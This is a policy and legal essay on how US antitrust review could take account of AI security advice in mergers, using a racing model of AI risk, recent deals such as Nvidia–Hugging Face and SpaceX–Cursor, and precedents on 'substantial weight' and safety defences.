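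| What each team knows | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 5, five teams | μ = 5, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 72% | 56% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 22% | 9.7% |

Having fewer teams is safer in most of these cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The risk is lowest when no team knows anything about capabilities, even its own, so sharing that information can make a race more dangerous.

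Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They think dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow be made to forget each other's capabilities. A competition authority that broke up a merged laboratory would face this problem, because the engineers on each side would know what the other could do.

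Under the formulas, a merger could also fail to lower the risk, or even raise it. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so a merger that cut five teams to four would leave the risk unchanged if it made the remaining teams 25 percent more hostile to one another. When capabilities are public, the leader's lead matters more than the number of teams behind it. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the second and third teams merged and halved that lead, the leader would cut its precautions and the chance would rise to 60 percent. This example extends the paper, in which all teams draw their capability from the same range whether or not they have merged, because companies usually merge expecting to become stronger.

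### Objections to the racing argument

The model uses no data and assumes a single race with one winner. AI companies today keep releasing new AI systems, sell them to customers who can switch, and face regulators and lawsuits. A company that falls behind one month may lead the next, which weakens the pressure to win regardless of the risk. The argument is stronger if one developer could gain a lead that others could never close.

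Even then, the model counts only one kind of harm, a disaster caused by skimping on safety. A sole developer would have no reason to skimp, so the argument implies that a monopoly would be safest. But the monopolist would own an extremely powerful technology that no rival could match. In the model, success is worth 1 to the monopolist whatever it does next, and effects on people outside the teams are left out. An owner that used its AI to take control of a government would count as a success in the model. A monopoly is also a single point of failure, because a thief would have to break into only one company to get the best system in the world.

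Having fewer rivals could also weaken the incentive to be safe. A bank may pay more for an AI model that is hard to hijack, and competing developers have a reason to find and publicise each other's flaws. The theoretical model omits these incentives because it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Corrigan and colleagues warn that acquisitions can reduce a large company's incentive to invest in innovation, and this probably applies to safety research too.

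Google's history with DeepMind is a rough test of the argument that acquisitions slow the AI race by reducing the number of developers. Google bought DeepMind, a potential rival, and merged it with its own AI team, Brain, as competition over generative AI grew. Yet the race did not obviously slow, and the merged unit has made Google's parent company a top competitor in it. The race might have been more intense if DeepMind had stayed independent, but nobody can check that. Still, the case shows why an AI security agency would have to consider whether a deal removes or creates a front-runner, as well as how many developers it leaves.

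### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests Nvidia was paying mainly for the company's position in the industry. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it.

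Theft of weights is a minor worry here because developers publish most of these models for anyone to download. Tampering matters more because an attacker who altered a popular model on the site could reach thousands of companies at once. The July attack is documented evidence that the platform was vulnerable, but it happened before the sale, so it doesn't show how Nvidia's ownership would affect security. It could support the deal, because Nvidia claims that its infrastructure and engineering can help improve the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation. But Nvidia is forecasting the results of its own purchase, and an agency would want to know exactly what the company would change.

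Nvidia's firmest promises concern competition. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, finds three of them in the company's filing with the securities regulator: that the platform will stay open, that users will keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and that Hugging Face will go on supporting other chip makers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also promised that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing. Huang resigned in November and returned within weeks, so for a short time the person who had made that last promise held no post at Nvidia.

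These promises do not oblige Nvidia to improve security, and one of them could hinder it. If an AI security agency wanted Hugging Face to remove a model that helped people make weapons, Nvidia could cite its promise that users may download what they choose. A competition authority might have welcomed the same promise as protection for rivals. No regulator has yet had to resolve such a conflict, but one could easily arise. Some officials in Washington already worry about powerful open models from Chinese laboratories, and Fortune describes fears that the government will restrict open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and Huang both signed a letter against such restrictions.

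The buyer, Nvidia, has security troubles. At a Senate hearing on December 3, senators questioned its CEO, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips reaching China and his relationship with a businesswoman suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026), he said that smugglers had probably taken chips into China and acknowledged not telling the board about the relationship. President Trump said he had seen nothing criminal. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University predicted that the damage could bring tougher conditions on big deals. The hearing concerned Nvidia as a whole, and none of this shows that Hugging Face would be less secure under its ownership. An agency judging the buyer would still have to consider it, though a market-share analysis would leave it out.

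As of December 4, Nvidia and Hugging Face still expected to close their deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Up to $1 billion would go towards retaining Hugging Face's employees, which could help keep the people who know its defences. DOJ has not announced any action. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), European antitrust authorities are also likely to scrutinise the deal. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases, so it would not normally review one by an American buyer.

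### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in early 2026. SpaceX launches military and intelligence satellites and runs the Starlink network, which the Pentagon uses, so the purchase put a developer of large models in the same company as critical defence infrastructure.

NDTV's *Pentagon Asked To Investigate Elon Musk's SpaceX For Chinese Ownership* describes a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Citing press reports and court testimony, they wrote that investors with ties to China had allegedly hidden purchases of SpaceX shares behind entities in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. They asked the Pentagon to disclose the extent of Chinese ownership, assess whether SpaceX needed safeguards against foreign influence, and determine whether CFIUS should review the investments, with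 an answer by February 20. The suspicion predated SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, but the senators said the deal made it more urgent. The letter does not establish that any Chinese investor obtained xAI's technology or influenced its decisions.

SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and four days later announced that it would buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (SatNews, 2026) reported the end of the regulatory steps on August 13. The deal closed the next day, 59 days after the announcement. A significant merger investigation usually takes far longer, so the antitrust review was almost certainly short, and an AI security agency would have had to give its advice within weeks.

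SpaceX and Cursor were already working together before the purchase. Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026) reports that an April agreement gave SpaceX the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the collaboration. The companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, before the deal closed. Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build "stronger models". This is the clearest documented case of a deal combining separate capabilities, although there is no evidence that the combination was dangerous. It also shows a gap in any rule limited to mergers, because stopping the purchase in August would not have recalled a model already on sale.

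The best-documented consequence since the deal closed is a loss of trust. In the week of the Hugging Face announcement, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI would withdraw its models from Cursor from November because it could not be sure that SpaceX would honour its contract. The report gives no sign that SpaceX had broken the terms. In the racing model, this looks like a rise in enmity. The deal's stated purpose is to help Musk's company catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would shrink the leaders' advantage. Both effects would raise risk in the model, even though the deal leaves one fewer independent company.

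It is harder to say what has happened to safety work at xAI. Mint mentions a series of job cuts and restructurings there but does not link them to either purchase or to safety staff. It also describes multibillion-dollar deals that let Anthropic and Google use SpaceX's computing resources. A serious breach at SpaceX could therefore also affect these competitors, depending on how well SpaceX separates their systems from its own.

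## What does "substantial weight" oblige an agency to do?

If an AI security agency found one of these dangers in a deal, it would send its recommendation to the FTC or DOJ, and the recommendation's effect would depend on the statute's wording. American statutes often require one agency to ask for another's opinion, and some also require it to follow that opinion. "Substantial weight" falls between these two requirements. No general law defines the phrase, so its meaning has to come from the statutes that use it and from the few disputes in which a company accused an agency of giving the advice too little weight.

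### From consulting to obeying

| Duty | Example | If the deciding agency disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consult a state's utility commission before letting a local phone company sell long-distance calls there | The FCC could decide otherwise, because Congress attached no particular weight to the state's view |
| Give due weight | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, must give due weight to the advice of fish and wildlife agencies | FERC must try to settle the difference, then publish findings that justify the rejection |
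| Give substantial weight | The FCC had to give substantial weight to the Attorney General's evaluation of the phone company's application | The FCC could still decide otherwise, but had to take the evaluation seriously |
| Accept some findings as binding | The Attorney General must accept health officials' scientific and medical findings about a drug | The Attorney General cannot depart from those findings |

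The table is ordered by how strong the wording sounds, which can mislead. Under section 10(j) of the Federal Power Act, every hydropower licence must contain conditions that protect fish and wildlife, and FERC has to start from the recommendations of the federal and state wildlife agencies. When FERC thinks a recommendation may conflict with the law, it must try to resolve the conflict with the agency, giving "due weight" to the agency's recommendations, expertise and legal responsibilities. If that fails, FERC may reject the recommendation only if it publishes findings, with reasons, that the recommendation is inconsistent with the law and that FERC's own conditions meet the duty to protect wildlife. Congress attached no such procedure to the FCC's duty, so the wildlife agencies' advice is probably better protected, even though "due weight" sounds weaker than "substantial weight".

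The wildlife agencies still have no veto under section 10(j), as a federal appeals court confirmed in *American Rivers v. FERC*. The same court held that FERC cannot reject the fish passages that the Interior or Commerce Secretary prescribes under section 18 of the Act, where Congress wrote that FERC "shall require" them.

In drug control, Congress divided the decision between two departments. Health officials must supply a scientific and medical evaluation before the Attorney General starts the normal procedure to place a drug under federal control. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(b), the evaluation binds the Attorney General on matters such as the drug's effects on the body. The Attorney General still weighs the law-enforcement evidence and makes the final decision, but may not control the drug if the health officials recommend against control. A recommendation in favour does not compel action. A similar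 merger rule could let the AI security agency determine what a model can do and the FTC determine whether the deal is lawful.

### Section 271 and the telephone companies

The closest precedent for the proposed clause is section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which grew out of the break-up of AT&T, once the dominant American telephone company. DOJ sued AT&T in 1974, and a 1982 consent decree made it give up its 22 local companies. The local companies kept their monopolies over the wires into people's homes. The decree barred them from selling long-distance calls because they could have obstructed long-distance rivals who needed those wires. Judge Silberman (1998) recounts in *SBC Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that DOJ was to report to the court on whether the ban was still necessary.

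In 1996 Congress replaced the decree and gave the decision to the FCC. A local company could enter the long-distance market in its home states, one state at a time, if it showed it had opened its local network to competitors. It had to meet a checklist of fourteen requirements, run the long-distance business through a separate affiliate, and persuade the FCC that its entry was in the public interest. The FCC had 90 days to decide.

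The FCC also had to consult the Attorney General, who could evaluate the application by any standard the Attorney General considered appropriate. DOJ's Antitrust Division did this work. The FCC had to give the evaluation "substantial weight", but Congress added that it would have no "preclusive effect" on any FCC decision, so the FCC could disagree and rule the other way.

Because the Attorney General could choose a standard, DOJ and the FCC could ask different questions. The FCC went through the checklist, while DOJ asked whether the company had "fully and irreversibly opened" local markets to competition. An AI security agency and the FTC would also ask different questions, but under the proposed clause the competition authority would receive the advice, not give it as DOJ did under section 271. The FCC could fit DOJ's concerns into a broad test that included the public interest, but the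 FTC would have to fit advice about stolen weights or dangerous capabilities into a test that concerns only competition.

### Oklahoma: advice with reasons and advice without

SBC, the local company in Oklahoma, applied in April 1997. To qualify, it had to point to a competitor that served both homes and businesses, and it named Brooks Fiber. Brooks had 20 business customers, and its four residential customers were its own employees on a free trial.

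The state's utility commission nevertheless supported the application. According to *State commissions actions bear watching*, an article in the trade magazine Lightwave, DOJ concluded that SBC did not meet the statutory criteria. The FCC (1997) acknowledged that it had to give the Attorney General's evaluation substantial weight and refused the application in June. SBC appealed, arguing among other things that the FCC should have deferred to the state commission.

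The appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 1998. Silberman noted that the FCC had relied explicitly on DOJ's comments, to which it owed substantial weight. Congress had also told the FCC to consult the state commission, but had not required it to give the commission's views any particular weight. The FCC had found the state commission's opinion unpersuasive because the commission did not explain how it had reached its conclusion.

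The ruling does not settle how far the FCC could depart from DOJ's evaluation, because the two had agreed. It does show that judges notice when Congress specifies how much weight one adviser's view should get but not another's. If the proposed clause required the FTC only to "consult" the AI security agency, companies could cite the Oklahoma ruling to argue that the FTC did not have to give the agency's view any special weight.

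### New York: the FCC departs from the advice

The question became pressing when Bell Atlantic applied to sell long-distance service in New York, where it ran the local network. The FCC approved the application in December 1999, the first time since the break-up that a local company had won such permission.

DOJ had sent a mostly favourable evaluation seven weeks earlier. The Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion of AT&T and Covad* (2000), a court filing, describes its objections. They concerned "hot cuts", in which Bell Atlantic's staff disconnect a customer's line and reconnect it to a competitor's equipment, and lines for DSL, which sends fast data over copper wires. DOJ also criticised the system through which competitors ordered parts of the network. It wanted Bell Atlantic to fix the problems before entering the long-distance market, and told the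 FCC that it "properly could deny" the application. But it accepted that the FCC might be able to approve it by the end of the review. In the evaluation, the Department of Justice (1999) advised the FCC not to rely on commitments about performance after entry.

AT&T, by then a long-distance company that wanted to keep Bell Atlantic out of its market, appealed together with Covad, which sold DSL service. They argued that the FCC had failed to give substantial weight to DOJ's findings on hot cuts. The appeals court rejected the argument in August 2000.

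The FCC had found that Bell Atlantic completed more than 90 percent of hot cuts on time, with outages in fewer than 5 percent and installation trouble on fewer than 2 percent of lines. It called this "a minimally acceptable showing". DOJ thought the problems were holding back competition. Tatel (2000), in *AT&T Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, explained that both agencies had used the same facts from New York's utility commission and disagreed only about what level of performance was good enough. Congress had left that decision to the FCC, as DOJ had acknowledged in its evaluation. If the court had forced the FCC to adopt DOJ's view, it would have given the evaluation the preclusive effect that Congress had ruled out.

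AT&T and Covad also relied on DOJ's conclusion that the hot-cut problems had reduced competition. The FCC answered that DOJ had not specified how or by how much they had done so, or what performance would be enough. The FCC had not studied this in detail itself and instead used the industry's performance measures, which the court found reasonable. An adviser's recommendation is therefore harder to disagree with if it names a standard and shows how far the company falls short of it.

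DOJ's advice had less effect in the dispute over DSL lines. Covad claimed that only 29 of every 100 lines it ordered arrived on time, after delays at each stage. Bell Atlantic's figures conflicted with this, and DOJ could not conclude from the evidence that the company's performance was acceptable. The FCC did not resolve the conflict. It judged Bell Atlantic's performance on all types of line together, arguing that demand for DSL was new, that the FCC had never told applicants what evidence to supply, and that New York was still developing standards. Bell Atlantic had supplied 1,165 DSL lines between June and September 1999, and 50,000 ordinary voice lines to the end of September, so even if every DSL line had been late, the overall on-time rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points.

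The FCC could thus give DOJ's evaluation "substantial weight" and still choose a measure on which DOJ's main doubt had little effect. Tatel accepted this because the statute did not clearly require a separate test for each type of line, and because interpreting it was the FCC's job. This part of the ruling rested on a doctrine of judicial deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a court might now examine the FCC's reading of the statute more closely.

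DOJ told the court that the FCC's treatment of DSL diverged from DOJ's analysis but did not disregard it. The FCC had acknowledged the factual disputes and decided on practical grounds that DOJ had not addressed. It might also have had information that arrived after DOJ filed its evaluation. AT&T and Covad therefore had to argue that the FCC had given DOJ's evaluation too little weight, even though DOJ did not make that complaint itself. An AI security agency might be equally reluctant to publicly accuse the FTC or DOJ of ignoring its advice, especially if it needed their cooperation on the next deal.

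DOJ's concern did have some effect later. The FCC announced that future applicants would have to supply separate and comprehensive evidence on DSL, so the next company could not use the same excuse.

Congress gave no fixed weight to the view of New York's utility commission, but the commission had more influence than that suggests. It had worked on opening the market for more than two years and had hired the consulting firm KPMG to test Bell Atlantic's ordering systems. The FCC would reject the commission's pricing decisions only if they broke basic principles or contained clear and substantial factual errors. The contrast with Oklahoma suggests that the evidence behind an agency's advice can matter as much as the weight Congress gives that advice.

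### How often did the FCC follow the advice?

The FCC's *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272* lists all 39 applications, filed between 1997 and 2003. The FCC approved 25 and refused five, and the companies withdrew nine. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications* lists 38 evaluations, one for each application except a Michigan one that the company withdrew after six weeks.

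Neither list records what DOJ recommended, so together they don't show how often the FCC followed its advice. DOJ had advised against all five applications that the FCC refused, so any outright departures from its advice must be among the 25 approvals. The New York approval departed from it in part, because DOJ wanted the problems fixed first but left approval open. An exact rate of agreement would have to count each such evaluation as a yes or a no, and some were neither.

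The withdrawals may hide some of the effect of DOJ's advice. In eight of the nine cases, DOJ had already filed its evaluation when the company withdrew. The companies refiled all eight applications within eleven weeks, combining two into one, and the FCC approved them all. A company could read an unfavourable evaluation, fix the problem and try again without receiving a refusal. But the lists do not give the companies' reasons, and an objection from the FCC's own staff could also have led a company to withdraw.

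Under section 271, DOJ usually filed its evaluation about five weeks after the application, which left the FCC nearly eight weeks to consider it. The normal first waiting period for a merger is shorter than those five weeks. DOJ could work that quickly because it had followed the industry for decades and repeatedly received similar applications. An AI security agency would need comparable knowledge of the laboratories before a deal arrived.

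### Railroads and job discrimination

Congress has also used the phrase for mergers. The Surface Transportation Board, which reviews railroad mergers in place of the FTC and DOJ, must approve a smaller merger unless it would substantially lessen competition and the harm outweighs the public interest in meeting significant transport needs. Under 49 U.S.C. 11324(d), the Board must give substantial weight to the Attorney General's recommendations on these questions, but only if the merger is part of a plan developed under a separate procedure in which the Transportation Secretary helps railroads consolidate. The rule doesn't cover mergers between two of the largest railroads, such as Union Pacific and Southern Pacific, whose merger the Board approved in 1996 although DOJ had urged it to refuse. A substantial-weight clause for AI acquisitions also risks missing many of the important deals if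 it omits acqui-hires.

Job discrimination law has an official definition of "substantial weight," which is unusual. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints of discrimination by employers, often after a state agency has looked at the same complaint. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-5(b), the EEOC must give substantial weight to the state's final findings and orders when it decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint.

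The EEOC's regulations define "substantial weight" as "full and careful consideration", as far as the supporting facts warrant it. A state's findings receive this weight only if its proceedings were fair and regular, its law is comparable in scope to federal law, and the findings serve the effective enforcement of federal law. The EEOC gives no weight to the state's conclusions of law when it applies federal law. The result was similar in the New York telephone case, where DOJ's evaluation could inform the FCC's view of the facts but could not decide what the Telecommunications Act meant.

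The Supreme Court set a further limit in *University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986). A state official had rejected an employee's claim of racial discrimination, and the university argued that the employee could not raise it again in federal court under the federal employment law. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress would have had little reason to tell the EEOC to give such findings only substantial weight if it had wanted them to be final.

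These comparisons are limited because a state agency has usually investigated the same kind of wrong as the EEOC, while an AI security agency's opinion on a merger would concern a different kind of harm from the one the FTC investigates. The condition that the two laws be comparable in scope would be hard to meet if applied to mergers.

### When advice nearly decides the matter

Advice can be nearly decisive even when Congress only requires an agency to consult. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that may harm a protected land or freshwater species. The Service responds with a written biological opinion, and the other agency makes the final decision.

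*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) arose after the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that an irrigation project on the Oregon-California border threatened two species of fish and recommended keeping two reservoirs above a minimum water level. Ranchers and irrigation districts who expected to receive less water sued. The government replied that they should blame the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project and was free to reject the advice.

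The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that the opinion was advisory in theory but had a "powerful coercive effect" in practice. An agency that departed from it had to explain why, and took a substantial risk if its own less expert reasons were wrong. The opinion also included a statement allowing the Bureau to harm some of the fish if it followed the Service's conditions. Without that protection, the Bureau and its employees could face heavy penalties, including imprisonment.

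If a clause only told the FTC to give the AI security agency's advice substantial weight, FTC officials would face no penalty for disagreeing. They could still feel pressure to follow the advice, because FTC lawyers know little about how to steal a model's weights, and an official who let a deal through against a written warning would have trouble defending the decision if a theft followed. The advice could therefore have more influence in practice than in law. That influence could also lead to lawsuits against the AI security agency, as it did for the Fish and Wildlife Service, although judges would first ask whether the recommendation had legal consequences of its own.

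### What the phrase requires

These cases support a fairly modest duty. The agency must obtain the advice before it decides, consider it with care, address the adviser's main points, and, if it departs from them, give reasons that fit the evidence. Merely stating that it gave the advice substantial weight would probably not be enough. The FCC made such a statement in the New York order, but the appeals court also examined why the FCC and its adviser disagreed.

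The agency does not have to agree with the advice or presume it correct until someone disproves it. It also does not have to accept the adviser's reading of the law the agency applies, or independently study every harm the adviser mentions. Substantial weight does not shift the burden of proof, which stays with the company under section 271 and with the government under Section 7.

The duty might be hard to enforce. The FCC had to issue a written decision on each application unless it let the company withdraw it, and competitors could appeal. When the FTC or DOJ decides not to challenge a merger, it often publishes nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress can overcome that presumption by giving the agency standards to follow, but "substantial weight" might be too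 vague to do so. If the FTC did sue, the judge would examine the merger, not how the FTC had handled the advice. So if the clause did not require a written reply, there might be no way to check whether the FTC had complied.

Suppose the AI security agency recommended against a purchase because the buyer could not protect the target's model from foreign hackers. The FTC would have to study the security findings and consider whether they were sound. It could accept all of them and still close the investigation, on the ground that poor protection against theft does not lessen competition. On the reasoning in the New York case, this would be a disagreement about the law, not a failure to give the advice substantial weight.

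## Can a competition authority stop a lawful deal because it is dangerous, or allow an unlawful one because it is safer?

Section 7 forbids an acquisition only if it may substantially lessen competition, so the FTC and an AI security agency can reach opposite conclusions about a deal without either making a mistake. If only the security agency objects, the FTC or DOJ would still need a judge to stop the deal, and the judge will ask about competition. If only the FTC or DOJ objects, it can allow the deal by not challenging it.

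| | The security agency supports the deal | The security agency opposes the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful under Section 7 | The companies close the deal | The FTC or DOJ can investigate and cause delay, but has no violation to prove |
| Unlawful under Section 7 | The FTC or DOJ can decline to sue, but states and private parties still can | The FTC or DOJ can sue, on competition grounds |

The agency's advice can matter even when antitrust law supports the same outcome. The FTC and DOJ bring few merger cases, and a warning about stolen model weights might persuade them to challenge a deal they would otherwise have allowed, or to reject a weak settlement. The companies might then call the antitrust case a pretext. AT&T tried this after DOJ sued to block its purchase of Time Warner in 2017, because it suspected that the real reason was President Trump's dislike of CNN, a Time Warner channel.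 The judge refused to make DOJ hand over records of its contacts with the White House, and AT&T won in 2018 because DOJ had not proved harm to competition.

### An outsider buys the smallest laboratory

Suppose five firms sell access to large AI models and have market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. The concentration index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, which makes the market highly concentrated under the 2023 Merger Guidelines. A property company with no AI business offers to buy the 10 percent firm. The security agency inspects the buyer's networks, concludes that foreign hackers could easily steal the firm's model weights, and recommends against the sale.

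After the sale, the market would still have five competitors with the same shares, so the index would still be 2,250. The guidelines presume a merger unlawful only if it raises the index by more than 100 points, so the FTC would have to prove harm in some other way.

It could argue that the property company was a future rival. *Draft Language Options for Mergers and Acquisitions and Additional Public Comment* (2026), by staff of the California Law Revision Commission, quotes a 1964 Supreme Court ruling that Section 7 covers the purchase of any company, "competitor or not", if the purchase is reasonably likely to restrain commerce. But it also cites appeals courts that wanted proof that the buyer "would likely" have entered the market on its own. Nothing suggests that the property company was about to train a large model.

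The FTC could also point to Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox, which the Supreme Court ruled illegal in 1967 even though Procter & Gamble sold no household bleach. The Court feared that Procter & Gamble's advertising budget would scare off Clorox's rivals, and thought Procter & Gamble might otherwise have entered the bleach market itself. But Clorox had almost half of that market, while the laboratory here is the smallest of five.

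The security evidence would still have some relevance in court. When the FTC asks for a preliminary injunction, the judge weighs its chance of winning and "the equities", meaning the fairness and public consequences of stopping the deal. A risk of theft by a hostile state could count as a public consequence and might decide a close case, but it could not make up for the lack of a violation.

The FTC's remaining option would be to delay the deal by issuing a second request, which the companies might spend months answering while the laboratory's engineers looked for other jobs. The property company might promise better security just to end the investigation, or abandon the deal. But once the companies had complied, the FTC would soon have to sue or let the deal close. It needs "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law before it can issue a complaint, and a recommendation about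 network security would not give it that reason.

### Two small laboratories merge

Now suppose the 15 percent firm wants to buy the 10 percent firm. The security agency supports the purchase because the smaller firm cannot afford to protect its weights and the larger one already protects its own effectively.

The index would rise by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 points, to 2,550. This is enough to trigger the presumption under the 2023 guidelines, and it would also have met the stricter test in the previous edition, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The separate presumption for shares above 30 percent would not apply, because the merged firm would have only 25 percent of the market.

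The result also depends on how the FTC defines the market. Suppose customers regard many tiny suppliers as good substitutes, and the five laboratories have only 80 percent of this wider market. Their shares fall to 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8 percent. The index is then about 1,440 before the merger and 1,632 afterwards, below the 1,800 that triggers the presumption. A merger may therefore be "unlawful" only in the sense that the FTC would probably win. Judge Richard Posner, whom the California staff quote, wrote in 1989 that courts should resolve doubts against the transaction. The staff found that many judges have since demanded more certainty from the government.

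The FTC could let the merger go ahead even if it thought the deal unlawful. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court would not make it act, reasoning that an agency has to decide how to spend its limited staff and money and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those decisions.

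The FTC could use this freedom without a weight clause, since AI policy already affects which cases it pursues. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to find any that might unduly burden AI innovation. A clause would mainly give officials a reason to cite when they closed a case, and perhaps some political cover.

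Closing the case would not make the merger lawful. If a later administration or a state sued, the two laboratories would still need a defence.

### Would safety be a defence?

The main obstacle is *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Week 4*. The Philadelphia National Bank and Girard, the second and third largest of 42 commercial banks in their area, needed approval to merge from the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. Under the Bank Merger Act of 1960, the Comptroller first had to obtain reports on competition from the Attorney General and the two other federal banking agencies. All three warned of substantial harm to competition. The Comptroller approved the merger anyway in February 1961, and the government sued the next day.

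The Supreme Court blocked the merger. The combined bank would have had at least 30 percent of the local market, and the Court held that a merger of this kind is presumed unlawful unless the companies clearly show that it will not harm competition. The banks defended the deal with arguments like those an AI laboratory might use.

The banks said that they had to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, answered that they could open branches there. A judge might likewise tell the 10 percent laboratory to hire better security engineers or rent protected servers instead of selling itself to a rival.

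The banks also argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York's for very large loans. Brennan refused to let a benefit in one market excuse harm in another, because that reasoning would have let every bank in Philadelphia merge into one, which would still have been smaller than the largest in New York. American laboratories that wanted to merge to keep up with Chinese ones would face the same problem, unless they could show that the Chinese companies already competed for the same customers.

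The banks' last argument was that the city needed a larger bank to attract business. Brennan answered that a merger which breaks Section 7 stays unlawful even if its wider benefits to society or the economy seem to outweigh the harm. He said that judges are not equipped to weigh one against the other, and that Congress had already made the choice when it banned anticompetitive mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike". A reduced risk of theft is a benefit of this sort, however important.

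Brennan left some room for defences. He distinguished mergers between two small firms that want to compete better with the leaders of their own market. The two laboratories could use that point, although together they would tie for second place. He also accepted that a merger might be necessary to save a bank from insolvency. Under today's failing-firm defence, a company that is about to collapse may sell to a rival if it has looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. Both arguments are about competition, the second because a laboratory that is about to collapse will soon stop competing anyway. The security agency's approval would add nothing to either argument unless the agency had evidence about the laboratory's finances or prospects.

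The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) dealt with safety more directly. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the government sued under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court replied that judges may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good. It reasoned that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. The Court also held that freedom of speech and association did not protect the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

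The engineers' argument resembles the racing argument for AI mergers, which is that competition makes developers careless and so fewer competitors are safer. But the engineers banned competitive bidding based on a general prediction, and they were judging their own conduct. An AI security agency would be a public body with evidence about one deal, and the danger might be much greater than that of a badly designed bridge. A sympathetic judge might try to distinguish the case on these grounds. However, the Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and the agency's greater credibility would not change that choice.

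### Is the rule lopsided?

So far, the security agency seems able to help an unlawful deal get approved but not to stop a lawful one, so a critic could fairly say that a clause meant to make AI safer would mostly lead to more mergers.

A simple calculation shows where this is right. Suppose that the FTC sues when

*p*(*H* + *S*) > *C*,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *H* is the harm to competition that it would prevent, *S* is the security harm that it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the case. If the deal makes AI safer, *S* is negative.

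Suppose *H* is 10 and *C* is 4. If *p* is 0.7, as it might be for the merger of the two small laboratories, *pH* is 7, which is more than *C*, so the FTC sues. If the agency then persuades the FTC that the merger would make AI safer, with *S* = −5, *p*(*H* + *S*) falls to 3.5 and the FTC drops the case. For a borderline merger with *p* = 0.3, *pH* is 3 and the FTC would normally not sue. If the agency's warning raised *S* to 5, *p*(*H* + *S*) would be 4.5 and the FTC would sue.

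The advice can therefore count for or against a deal when the FTC has some chance of winning. For the outsider's purchase, that chance, *p*, is close to zero, so even a serious warning has little effect on the result. The critic is right about clearly lawful deals, but not about the many whose legality is uncertain.

If *S* is enormous, as it would be for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, *p*(*H* + *S*) can exceed *C* even when the FTC is almost certain to lose. An official who took the warning at face value might therefore bring a hopeless case just to delay the deal. The requirement of a reason to believe the law is being broken exists partly to prevent such suits, and companies could seek sanctions against government lawyers who sued without any basis.

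The agency's approval affects only the authorities required to consider it, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still challenge the deal.

### Would a weight clause change Section 7?

The companies or the FTC might argue that the clause had changed the law. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that leaves part of it without effect. They would say that if Congress told the FTC to give substantial weight to security advice when it reviews acquisitions, security must have become part of the test for whether an acquisition is lawful.

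Even without this reading, the clause could influence which deals the FTC investigates, which facts it gathers and what settlement it accepts. The clause would instruct the FTC and DOJ, but the judge in a merger case applies Section 7, whose wording would not change.

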